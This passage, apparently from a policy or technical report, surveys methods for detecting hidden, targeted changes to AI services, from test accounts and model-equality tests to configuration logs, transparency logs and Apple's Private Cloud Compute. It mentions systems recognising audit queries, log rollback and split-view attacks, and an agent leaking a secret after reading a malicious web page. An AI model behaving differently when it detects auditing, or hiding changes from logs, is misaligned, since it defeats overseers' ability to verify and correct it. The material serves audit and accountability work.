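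Suppose a rule applies only to new accounts in Canada on the free plan, and the auditor starts from an old, paid American account. Changing only the account's age, country or plan would never trigger the rule. If the auditor started from an affected customer, changing any one of those three traits would restore normal answers. With ten two-valued traits, the auditor would need to test 11 profiles instead of all 1,024 combinations. Detecting a 50-point effect would take about 300 requests after correcting for ten comparisons. The auditor would first have to find an affected customer, perhaps through a complaint.

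### Test accounts with realistic histories

Some rules depend on facts about the account that nobody can put into a prompt. To check for these rules, an auditor can register *test accounts* with chosen traits, use them long enough to build a history, and send the same questions from each.

Auditing AI products through their ordinary web pages takes considerable work. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of memory in five commercial AI agents, had to use this method because the APIs did not include long-term memory. A person logged in to each account, solved the CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block automated software) and completed two-factor authentication. Software then ran the conversations unattended. On Replika, a companion chatbot, the software had to type each message one character at a time.

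The account's location also has to be believable. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers used 100 residential internet addresses through a commercial service. They matched the accounts' languages and time zones to those addresses and checked that the browser did not reveal its real location.

Language models can now operate audit accounts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes accounts in which a model plays a person with an assigned age, city, race, education and one of nine political types. But a persona determines only how the account behaves. It cannot give the account a three-year history, an employer's email address or an old payment record, any of which a targeting rule could use.

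One account per profile is enough if a rule applies to everyone who fits the profile. If the rule applies to a random 10 percent of them, the auditor needs 29 accounts per profile for a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected account.

Auditors also need to save what the accounts receive right away. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) ran test accounts on TikTok and Instagram and requested data from the platforms' research interfaces months later. The platforms could not supply posts that had since disappeared. A chatbot's answer may be even harder to recover, because the same question can produce a different answer the next day.

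### Panels of volunteers

Volunteers have the real histories that test accounts lack. They can donate past conversations or replay a researcher's questions through their own accounts, as in the Princeton audit of ChatGPT. Replaying usually provides stronger evidence because everyone asks the same questions and the auditor can compare the answers, whereas a donated conversation shows only what one person received.

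Real accounts also contain details that an auditor would be unlikely to invent. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of software development, 14 of the 20 participants reviewed the memories ChatGPT had saved about them. They found most of them accurate, but several noticed entries that were outdated or came from a single conversation they did not consider important. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* shows what researchers can learn from a larger collection of logs, including 7,051 separate updates to users' memories.

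The main weakness of a volunteer panel is its size. If a change affects 300 of one million accounts, a random panel of 160 people, the size of the first Princeton panel, would include an affected account only about 5 percent of the time. If all 300 accounts are in a group of 5,000, 50 volunteers from that group would include one about 95 percent of the time, so a panel works best when researchers recruit from a group they already suspect is affected.

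Volunteers may also differ from people who don't volunteer. A law firm that handles confidential cases would probably not install research software, even if the behavior change targeted the firm.

### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An auditor can also ask whether two accounts or API addresses lead to the same model, without deciding in advance what might differ. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. In their main experiments, they sent 25 prompts about ten times each to both endpoints, then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions with the same token. If *s* is the average similarity, the distance between endpoints A and B is

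*s*(A, A) + *s*(B, B) − 2 × *s*(A, B)

If both endpoints serve the same model in the same way, answers from different endpoints resemble each other as much as answers from the same endpoint do, so the distance is close to zero. The auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times, measuring the distance again each time, to learn how large a distance chance would produce.

With a false positive rate of 5 percent, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent for models that the researchers had compressed or altered to watermark their text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, while chance would explain only one or two.

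The test could also detect retraining on unrelated material. After the researchers trained a Llama model on computer code, the test detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time. Retraining aimed at one topic might therefore change a model's output on other topics too. But harmless retraining would cause similar changes, and a rule in the serving software that acted only on one topic would not affect output on others.

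Later researchers studied operators who substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the promised model. The method adjusts for legitimate differences in settings, which tend to shift all the answers together, then counts the answers that still look unusual. When the researchers calibrated an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate the same differences, it detected nothing with 200 requests and a 10 percent substitution rate.

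API-TAIL usually did much better, but it performed poorly in some settings. In one, the substitute was an older release served from its developer's own platform. The method never detected it at a 10 percent substitution rate and detected it only 7 percent of the time at 25 percent.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask endpoints for random numbers or strings, because models differ in which outputs they favor when asked for random ones. They use a pilot run to calculate, before an audit begins, how many requests it will need. That number is roughly inversely proportional to the share of requests that go to a substitute model.

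| Test | Requests per endpoint | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 | 5% | Median of 77.4% when every answer comes from a compressed or watermarked model |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 | At most 6.9% on any of 26 honest endpoints | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings when 10% of requests go to another model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Set by the pilot run | 1.7% | 85% on average when 30% go to another model, for pairs that are easy enough to distinguish |

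These substitution rates are far above the 0.03 percent in the running example. At 0.03 percent, 200 requests would include a substituted one only 6 percent of the time. But the researchers mostly assumed that the operator picks which requests to substitute at random. If the operator instead uses a rule to select accounts, 250 requests from an affected account might be enough.

A law firm that uses a model through an API could therefore run the test itself and compare the results with those from an unrelated account. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that repeatedly asks a model to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colors. Each audit takes 250 requests, which the researchers estimate costs between $0.003 and $0.048. The test had high detection rates when another model answered all the requests.

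A positive result would not prove that anyone had replaced the model. Miao and colleagues found that changing the configuration can be enough to fail their test. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of providers that offered the same model, and their method flagged 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to real differences in compression and low-level software.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies Gao and colleagues' test to resold access to well-known models. It warns that passing the test does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the samples evaluated. For example, twenty-five passages from Wikipedia would not trigger a behavior change limited to questions about tax law.

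### Continuous tests on live systems

The same idea can reveal changes over time if the auditor compares today's answers with earlier ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent requests to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Their method sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities the model assigns to possible first tokens of its answer. They identified nine likely changes across 14 endpoints from one provider, Fireworks.

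At GPT-4.1's prices, this monitoring would cost about $0.14 per endpoint per year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. It was also more sensitive to small changes that the researchers made deliberately. But only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned the probabilities it requires.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitor models for changes using prompts where the model is almost evenly divided between two first words for its response. With the randomness setting at its minimum, even a tiny change to the model can switch which word it produces. They checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

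The researchers counted a change only if the answers were stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days after, which would exclude a setting active only on weekends. Testing hourly instead of daily would cost an average of about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

Frequent testing can produce many false alarms. An hourly test with a 5 percent false alarm rate would produce about 438 a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses *e-values*, which let a monitor accumulate evidence and stop at any time. An e-value is a number that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. In the simplest version, the monitor multiplies the e-values from successive tests. If the model stays the same, the product has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20.

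Continuous monitoring covers only the accounts and topics in the tests. A company could run it with a test account in each of the 200 groups. An outsider with one API account would see changes only to the service that account receives.

### Comparing two versions

Most of these tests detect a change without describing it. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of an original and a modified model, then describes the differences in words.

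One method for comparing two models sorts prompts into groups with similar subjects and has both models answer them. For each group, another AI model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a sentence describing how the two models differ. A judge model then receives this sentence and new answers, and rates which model each answer resembles more, without being told which model wrote it. The proposed difference counts only if these ratings separate the two models better than chance, after a correction that keeps the expected share of false findings at 5 percent.

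To test the method, the researchers instructed a model to adopt each of 36 personas and ran the comparison four times per persona. The method identified the persona in all 144 comparisons. On average, 65 percent of the prompt groups about other subjects produced a correct description of the persona.

The method also found side effects of real modifications. After Pope and colleagues edited ten facts in a Llama model, including one about Albania's capital, the model often brought up Albanian or Soviet politics in answers about other subjects. A conventional measure based on yes-or-no questions showed almost no change. In a model that others had trained to forget Harry Potter, the researchers found no differences in 135 groups of prompts about values and personality, but did find them in about 10 of 50 groups of factual sentences for the model to complete.

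The prompt groups work like strata, so if one of them matches the topic that a change targets, unaffected prompts don't dilute the comparison within that group. At about $0.09 per proposed difference, covering 200 groups would cost about $18. The method scored perfectly on the personas, but each persona applied to every answer, so that result does not show that the method can find a small slice. Pope and colleagues warn that the method can miss rare failures and that finding prompts for a narrow effect can be hard.

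The comparison also requires access to both versions. A company can keep the old version and run both with the account details of different customer groups, which would let it find changes that apply only to certain accounts or regions. Outsiders usually lose access when the company retires the old version, so they have to save its answers before then.

### Systematic follow-up of complaints

Complaints can direct all of these methods to the right people, because people harmed by a change have a reason to complain. Suppose a service has a million accounts, and one in 1,000 complains in a normal week. That makes 1,000 complaints overall and five from each group of 5,000 accounts. If a targeted change affects 300 users in one group and leads 15 of them to complain, the total rises to 1,015, which is well within the usual weekly variation. But complaints from that group rise from 5 to 20, which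 would almost never happen by chance.

To find a small affected group through complaints, the company has to record which group each complaint comes from, along with the time, product and model version. An engineer can then resend the failed request with the customer's settings and with the default ones. This paired test starts from someone who may be affected.

Complaints have stronger evidence behind them than any other design, since they led to the discovery of the Claude faults in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, complaints about Opus 3 led Anthropic to reverse the change behind the compiler bug in that model. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had no clear way to connect online reports to its recent changes.

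Follow-up on user complaints can fail even when the users are right. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response before the company confirmed the faults. Complaints are least useful when a change is too subtle for users to notice.

### Why audits should resemble ordinary use

A system may respond differently to auditors than to customers, as Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, warn that a dishonest provider could recognize unusual test questions and use the promised model only for those. Miao and colleagues note that auditors and customers may receive different shares of substituted answers.

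Audit traffic that differs from ordinary use can also give misleading results, even when nobody intends to deceive. Test accounts are often new, have empty memories and send many short questions in a row. A router could easily send such traffic to another model.

Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a test that works with prompts like those of real users and sends each prompt to the endpoint only once. The auditor needs a copy of the promised model, which writes many answers to the same prompt. The auditor ranks the endpoint's answer among them by how predictable its words are. If the models are the same, the endpoint's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so an uneven spread of ranks across many prompts indicates a difference.

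Some of the cheapest tests use one-letter messages or requests for random numbers, which few customers send. API-TAIL is more realistic because it uses ordinary conversations, code and mathematics, but the auditor needs the promised model's weights and the computing power to score the answers.

Longer audits need a believable setting as well as believable questions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes instructions for an AI auditor to write the message that would naturally come next in a conversation. In one type of audit, the auditor only observes, and the agent being tested has to search through realistic clutter to find anything interesting.

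An auditor can check whether a system gives test accounts special treatment by asking volunteers to repeat some of the test accounts' questions. If volunteers and test accounts with similar traits consistently get different answers, either the test accounts are unrealistic or the system is treating them differently. In both cases, the auditor can no longer assume that the test accounts represent customers.

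### Limits set by privacy, consent and terms of service

Test accounts often require false personal details and automated use, which many consumer services forbid. In 2020, a US federal court held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that researchers who violate a website's terms by creating false accounts do not commit a crime under the country's main computer fraud law. Companies can still close the accounts, and other countries have different laws.

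This risk remains even when volunteers consent. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with a browser extension that volunteers had installed. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms, but that data may differ from what users saw.

Donated conversations can also contain information about people who never agreed to take part, such as a lawyer's clients or a nurse's patients. If the conversations come from a work account, the employer may have to consent too. Letting volunteers review and redact each answer, as the Princeton researchers did, protects privacy better than collecting whole histories, but volunteers may remove the detail that caused the unusual answer.

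Replaying questions can also affect the volunteer's account. If the assistant saves a memory from a researcher's question about abortion or bankruptcy, the volunteer could get different answers for months. Researchers can reduce this risk by turning off memory, but then they cannot test the effects of memory.

Auditors inside a company can select accounts directly, but customers may not have agreed to let auditors read their conversations. Auditors can avoid much of this problem by sending synthetic requests that carry a group's account details.

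### Matching the design to the slice

Some changes affect too few accounts for sampling to be practical. If a rule names one account out of a million, an auditor would have to check 950,000 random accounts for a 95 percent chance of including it. Comparing groups would help little, because one account hardly changes its group's result. The account's owner could find the change by comparing answers with someone else, but an auditor would have to know which owner to ask.

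| Design | User traits | Account | Topic | Region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified sampling | If the company records them | Groups of accounts | If the sample is of requests | If recorded | If the sample covers each hour |
| Paired tests | Traits the auditor can vary | Only with access to several accounts | Yes | Only with control of the network address and account country | If repeated |
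| Test accounts | Traits the auditor can imitate | New accounts, but not long histories | Yes | Yes, with a believable location | While the accounts are running |
| Volunteer panels | If people with those traits join | The volunteers' own accounts | Yes | Where volunteers live | During the study |
| Continuous tests | Only the profiles tested | Only the accounts tested | Only the topics tested | Only the regions tested | Yes, if frequent enough |
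| Comparison of two versions | If the tests include user details | If the tests include account details | Yes, with suitable prompts | If the tests include the region | Changes between the two versions |
| Follow-up of complaints | If users notice | If users notice | If users notice | If users notice | If users report when it happened |
| Beyond every sampling design | A trait nobody recorded or guessed | One named account whose owner does not take part | A secret phrase that ordinary questions never contain | A place where nobody tests | A setting removed before testing began |

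## Configuration records and proof that users get the same system

Sampling a model's answers is very unlikely to find a rule that affects one account in a million, but the company's software has to store that rule to apply it. Investigators with access to the company's systems can therefore search the rules instead of the answers. People outside the company cannot read the rules, so engineers have developed ways for users to check that a service offers everyone the same software.

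### An inventory of targeting rules

An inventory of targeting rules is a table with a row for every rule that changes the service for some requests. Each row lists the rule's condition, the setting it changes, who wrote it, who approved it, when it expires and its *audience*, the number of accounts that match the condition.

Suppose an assistant has one million accounts and 600 active rules. An investigator searches the database for every rule that applies to fewer than 1,000 accounts and finds four.

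| Audience | Accounts | What the rule changes | Author | Approver | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named account | 1 | Sends requests to an older model | Support engineer | None | None |
| Staff testing a voice feature | 85 | Turns the feature on | Product engineer | Product manager | Two weeks |
| One law firm | 200 | Adds a sentence to the system prompt | Account manager | Sales director | None |
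| Hospitals in a pilot program | 640 | Makes the filter stricter on drug questions | Safety engineer | Head of safety | Three months |

The single-account rule stands out because nobody approved it and it never expires. The query finds the rule every time, even though a random sample would almost certainly miss the affected account. The engineer may simply have helped a customer with a bug and then forgotten about the rule. An expiry date would have ended it automatically.

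The investigator can run this query without reading anyone's conversations. Usage analysis has to hide small groups to protect privacy, but an inventory describes the company's own instructions, so internal investigators can look at its smallest entries.

The query is reliable only if the audience counts are accurate. The software should test each condition against the real list of accounts, because a rule labeled "European beta users" might match three people. Rule order also affects the counts. If the system applies only the first rule that matches an account, a rule that matches 50,000 accounts may take effect for only 300 because earlier rules apply to the rest. When a rule refers to a saved list of customers, someone can change its audience by editing the list, so the inventory has to track those edits.

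Investigators also need to look for small groups that a rule leaves out. If a rule gives a new model to 999,800 accounts, a search for rules that apply to few accounts would miss the 200 that keep the old model. Neither search would find rules that select by topic, since any account can ask about the topic. Finding a rule like Anthropic's silent limits on Claude Fable 5 therefore requires counting the requests it affects instead of the accounts.

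### A record of what each request received

The inventory describes what the software is supposed to do. The company has to save the applied configuration for each request, along with the server group and the rules that matched, to know what the software did. The record does not need to include the text of the conversation. One-kilobyte records for ten million requests a day would take up about 10 gigabytes a day, which is cheap to store.

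*Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) proposes a version of this record called a route receipt. It lists the model the customer requested separately from the model that served the request, so the receipt shows any switch to a weaker model. An ordinary user might see a label such as "answered in fast mode", while an auditor could see the exact version. If the company removes a detail, it should say so on the receipt and give the reason.

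An investigator can search these records for rare configurations. Software computes a *hash* of each record's settings, a short fingerprint that changes if any setting changes, and counts how many accounts share each hash. The investigator has to leave out memory because it would make almost every hash unique. A prompt that only one law firm received would then produce a hash with one of the lowest counts, even if the inventory contained no rule about the firm.

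Comparing the records with the inventory can also reveal accidents. In August 2025, Anthropic's software sent some Claude requests to the wrong servers. No one had written a rule to do this, so an inventory would have looked normal. A record of which server group handled each request could have shown short requests arriving at servers configured for very long ones.

### Replaying requests with and without a rule

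These records show that two customers had different settings, but not whether the difference affected their answers. To measure the effect, an investigator can *replay* stored requests the rule applied to. They run each request with the rule on and with it off, keep every other setting the same, and compare the results.

Suppose the sentence in the law firm's system prompt raised the refusal rate on the firm's requests from 5 to 40 percent. The investigator would need about 20 of those requests in each arm to detect the change reliably. The firm's 200 accounts are unusually busy and send 0.2 percent of all requests, so the overall refusal rate would rise only from 5 to 5.07 percent. Detecting that rise would take about 1.5 million requests per arm.

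Random variation complicates the comparison. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which the open model Qwen-3-235B produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs of the same input, even though the software always picked the most probable next token. The investigator therefore has to run each request several times under both settings.

*EigenAI* (2026) describes a system designed to remove this variation. The system runs the model on one type of graphics chip with fixed software and issues a signed receipt for each answer, so that others can rerun a disputed request and check that the result matches exactly. This would be harder for a service like Claude, which runs on three kinds of chip.

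Replay also requires data that the company may have deleted. OpenAI normally keeps no prompts or responses for API customers who have a zero-retention agreement, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*. Anthropic requires business customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Under either policy, the request behind a six-week-old answer might be gone unless the customer had kept a copy. The investigator would also need the old model, the user's stored memory as it was at the time, and any web pages the assistant had read.

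Even if the company still has the conversations, customers may not want its staff to read them. Synthetic requests avoid this problem, but they may not resemble the firm's real work. The replay could also run inside protected hardware that releases only the results. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a similar investigation in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*. An AI agent had leaked a user's secret after reading a malicious web page. A second agent examined the saved messages inside the protected system and reported the cause without revealing the secret to the company. A replay could similarly report only how often the model refused with and without the rule.

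### What configuration records miss

A configuration record cannot reveal a behavior planted in the model's weights, because it will list the same weights for every user and no unusual rules. It also cannot reveal a behavior planted in the smaller models that act as filters. For example, a classifier trained to treat one firm's name as suspicious would appear in the record as an ordinary version number.

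Harmless-looking rules can also combine to cause a problem. One rule might insert the user's employer into the system prompt. Another might tell the assistant to avoid detailed dosage figures when the person seems to work with vulnerable patients. A reviewer could reasonably approve both, yet together they might stop a nurse at a children's hospital from getting an answer she needs. Twenty on/off rules allow about a million combinations. The records at least narrow these down to the ones real users received, and an investigator can replay the rare ones.

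Someone who controls the records can also falsify them. An employee who adds an unauthorized rule might delete its row from the inventory, or the company might remove embarrassing entries before an audit.

### Append-only logs and separate custody

In an *append-only log*, people can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. In a simple design, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 500, its hash changes and no longer matches the hash stored in entry 501. They would have to recompute every later entry to hide the edit.

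An administrator with full control of the log could rewrite its entries and recompute the hashes in seconds. To make such changes detectable, the company sends the latest hash every hour to an auditor or another organization that its engineers cannot control. If the administrator then rewrites earlier entries, the log no longer matches the auditor's hashes. The hashes do not reveal the rules themselves, so the auditor can detect tampering without access to confidential settings.

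The log also has to be complete, because an untampered log proves very little if an engineer can change the live service without creating an entry. The serving software should reject any configuration that is not in the log. With this check, the person who bypassed xAI's review process and changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 might still have made the edit, but it would have left a permanent entry with the time and the credentials used.

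Shiina and colleagues describe two further attacks. In a *rollback*, the operator presents a version of the log that lacks the latest entries. In a *split view*, the operator keeps two versions and shows each to different people. Readers can detect both attacks by comparing the versions they received, or by relying on independent witnesses to compare them.

The CORDE system keeps the log inside a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a computer whose hardware prevents even the machine's owner from reading or altering the programs inside. Through *remote attestation*, the hardware signs a hash of the software it started, and a user's device checks this hash against the expected value.

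Attestation alone does not stop a split view, because the company could run two genuine copies of the log software and write to one while showing users the other. In CORDE, each log creates its own cryptographic key. Before sending data, the user's device checks which key the AI service is using for its log, and it checks for the same key when the user later reads the log.

CORDE requires an AI service to log the contents, recipient and reason before it sends information derived from a user's data to the company or anyone else. The user can read these entries later. In a test with frequent calls to outside tools, logging made tasks take 0.44 percent longer. A similar system could log the applied configuration before each answer, giving the law firm its own record of the rules it had received. Nobody has shown that this would add as little time, but a configuration record is small.

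### From website certificates to software releases

Customers can use a private log to check how they were treated and a public *transparency log* to check whether they were offered the same thing as everyone else. The best-known example of a transparency log is Certificate Transparency, which protects the certificates browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine.

It addresses a targeted attack. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, created a false one for Google, and attackers used it mainly against people in Iran. Everyone else still received Google's real certificate, so a check from another country would have found nothing wrong. Certificate Transparency makes such a certificate public in several steps:

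1. The company that issues a certificate submits it to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include it.
2. The log hashes every certificate, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, called the root, represents the whole list. It then signs the root.
3. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject a public website's certificate if it comes without the required promises from logs.
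4. Anyone can ask the log to prove that it contains a certificate. In a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. Another short proof shows that today's list contains all of yesterday's entries.
5. Google and other website owners watch the logs for certificates that they did not request.
6. Observers compare the signed roots they receive. Two incompatible roots for lists of the same length are evidence of a split view.

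An attacker can still create a false certificate, but has to publish it where the website's owner can find it.

*Binary transparency* applies the same method to software. For example, the Go programming language's tools normally check the public code they download against a log of hashes, so everyone who requests a given version of a library should get identical files. Someone who wanted to send an altered version to one programmer would have to record its hash publicly. The log gives others a chance to inspect the code, but it cannot show whether the code is safe.

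### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple extended this approach to AI with Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles requests too demanding for the models on an iPhone or Mac. Willison (2024) compared PCC's log to those used for certificates. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements. The servers must use personal data only to answer the request and then delete it. Technical measures must enforce the guarantees. Staff must have no special access that bypasses them. Attackers must not be able to target particular users. Outside researchers must be able to verify the guarantees.

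When an iPhone uses PCC, it prepares a request containing the prompt, the desired model and the model's settings. It attaches a single-use credential that proves the device may use the service without identifying its owner. Another company relays the request, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. A load balancer, which has no information about the user's identity, then offers the phone a small set of servers.

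The phone checks a signed hash of each server's software against a public transparency log. It encrypts the request only for servers whose software appears in the log, so other servers cannot read it. Apple promises to publish every production version of this software for inspection within 90 days of logging it or once the relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner.

Apple's non-targetability requirement is meant to protect users' data. An attacker who takes over a few servers should be unable to steer a chosen user's requests to them. Apple does not promise that everyone will get equally good answers, but the design makes unequal treatment harder because a load balancer with no information about a user cannot single out that user for a weaker model.

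A targeted change could still be made on the phone, which chooses the model and writes the request. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found that Apple's devices choose between the local model and PCC without telling the user. To rule out a targeted change, a user would need assurance about the software on both the device and the server.

Dittmar and colleagues also found differences between Apple's documentation and the running service. They were able to use some "one-time" tokens two to five times. Apple's servers did not check the signature on another token, although the published source code includes that check. The server that processes a request receives enough information to link it to other requests from the same device. A compromised server could perhaps use this to recognize a returning device, though Apple limits the risk by giving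 the full set of information only to that server.

Dittmar and colleagues examined mostly compiled code, because Apple publishes only part of the source. Researchers also cannot build the software themselves and get a file identical to Apple's. The team did find that PCC's answers did not depend on a user's earlier requests, and that the model stayed the same throughout their tests from December 2025 to early March 2026.

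Apple also hired Ernst & Young, whose *Independent Service Auditor's Assurance Report* (2026) covers Apple's controls over how it sets up PCC servers. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service would also run on Google's cloud, with an append-only record of every piece of hardware. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer.

### When the log contains two valid versions

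A transparency log can prove that a server runs one of the published versions, but different users may still get different versions. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) describes a simulation, not run on Apple's servers, in which two servers processed 27 photographs. One deleted the data afterward, and the other kept information derived from the images. The log contained both versions, so the user's software accepted both, and the two servers returned identical photographs. When the researchers removed the second version from the log, the software rejected it, which showed that the check worked.

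An operator could log two versions of an assistant and give the worse one to a single law firm. The firm's devices could detect that their hash differed from other customers', but only if someone compared the hashes. Allowing only one valid version at a time would prevent this, but would also rule out gradual releases. A practical compromise would be to publish the number of active versions, along with each one's purpose and expiry date.

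WhatsApp's Private Processing is a service for AI features such as message summaries. Before connecting, the user's device checks the server's software against a log run by another company, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). Trail of Bits' review, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), reported problems including log items that did not expire and a verification check that could fail silently. If such flaws remained, an operator might be able to keep some users on an outdated version that still passed the check.

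### What an AI service could log

The weights are the simplest item to log, because a company can publish their hash without revealing the model. *Attestation Architecture*, the documentation of Tinfoil, which sells private AI services, describes servers that reject weights that do not match the published hash. Companies can also log hashes of system prompts. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) explains that the internet company Cloudflare keeps a log for WhatsApp's summaries that includes hashes of the prompts. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's confidential AI service goes further by publishing which versions of the model, its supporting software and the system prompt it has approved.

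Targeting rules are harder because their purpose is to treat people differently. But a company could put all of them in one file, publish the file's hash and have every server use that file. Customers would still get different settings, but a rule about one account would be in the same file that is used for everyone. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes a similar scheme that covers the weights, the serving code, and the policies for filtering answers and choosing words, with a signed log of every change.

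Users could not tell from a hash alone whether the file contained an unfair rule. Publishing the full text would let them check, but it could expose customers' names and help attackers get around safety filters. An independent auditor could instead read the rules in confidence and confirm that the file matches the published hash.

| Part of the service | Can it be the same for everyone? | What the company could log |
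|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, for each version | Hash of the weights |
| System prompt | Yes, apart from details such as the date | Text or hash of the template |
| Targeting rules | Yes, if every server applies one complete file | Text or hash of the file |
| Output filters | Yes | Hashes of the classifiers and their thresholds |
| Personal memory | No | Hash of the code that reads and writes it |

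Personal memory is useful because it contains facts specific to each user, such as a nurse's saved notes, so it cannot be the same for everyone. Users could at least check that the same software creates and reads everyone's memories, and inspect a private log of the entries that affected their own answers.

Cryptographers are working on proofs that do not depend on special hardware. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the company publishes a hash of its model and returns a cryptographic commitment to some of the model's internal calculations with each answer. An auditor can later check randomly chosen requests. These checks would catch a company that often substituted a cheaper model, but would probably miss a change to one account unless its owner asked for an audit. The checks require about one kilobyte of data per token, so ten million 500-token answers a day would produce about 5 terabytes of data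 daily, which the company would store until it deleted them.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes proofs that anyone could check on an ordinary computer while the weights and system prompt stay secret. But a secret prompt could still contain an instruction about one customer. To rule that out, the proof would have to show that the prompt matched a public hash.

Companies have so far used these protections mainly to keep data private, and coverage varies. Google had an outside auditor check the design of its Private AI Compute service and plans to let outsiders verify more of the service later. NCC Group (2025) reviewed how that service matches its software to a transparency log. In its full report on WhatsApp's summaries, NCC Group (2025) wrote that complete verification would require every file to be open source and covered by attestation. Few companies would make their most valuable models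 open source, so outsiders will probably have to rely on hashes and auditors to check the weights.

### Published system prompts

Some companies publish their system prompts. xAI started doing so after the unauthorized change to Grok in May 2025, and Anthropic publishes dated versions of the prompts for its Claude apps. Readers can see how each company wants its assistant to behave and compare versions to find changes.

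A published prompt is only part of what the model receives. No published instruction explained why Grok searched for Elon Musk's posts, for example. Anthropic's published prompts do not apply to its API, where developers write their own. A company can also change a model's internal calculations or add a stricter filter, as Anthropic's plans for Fable 5 allowed, without changing the system prompt.

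The published default also does not prove what a particular account received. A targeting rule could add one sentence for hospital accounts while the published text remained accurate for everyone else. A nurse could ask the assistant to print its prompt and compare the result with the published text, much as Grok's users did in February 2025. But the model might reproduce the prompt inaccurately, or the extra sentence might include an instruction not to reveal it. A device that checked the prompt's hash before sending each request would provide much stronger evidence.

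*Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine AI developers on what they disclose about their models after deployment. On average, they earned 44.4 percent of the available points, with OpenAI scoring highest and Meta lowest. The study separately rated seven companies that host other developers' models. Six met three of the four criteria, and they fell short mainly by not fully disclosing changes such as compressing a model to make it cheaper to run.

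### What the law lets auditors see

Most people will never be able to inspect a company's rules, so access for independent auditors matters. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train.

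The company must give auditors "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted copies of documents it publishes under the act. The clause does not mention system prompts, targeting rules or account records. Whether an auditor could demand them depends on what the audit covers, which is mainly the company's plan for managing catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, certain autonomous conduct or loss of control.

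If a rule turned off the biological weapons filter for one account, an auditor would have a strong argument for seeing it, because the rule could undermine the company's safety plan. A rule that gave one law firm worse advice would probably fall outside the audit. The auditor also has to assess the company's internal controls in detail, and those controls could include how the company approves configuration changes, but the act does not require the auditor to search for targeted rules.

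The act's disclosure requirements have a similar gap. When a company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish any "generally applicable restrictions" on its use, which would not include a restriction on one customer. Companies must also report unauthorized changes to a model's weights that result in death or injury, but the act does not list unauthorized changes to prompts or rules as a separate kind of incident.

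The government may see less than the auditor does, because companies can redact trade secrets and security information from the version of the report they give to the state. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted report. The company must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

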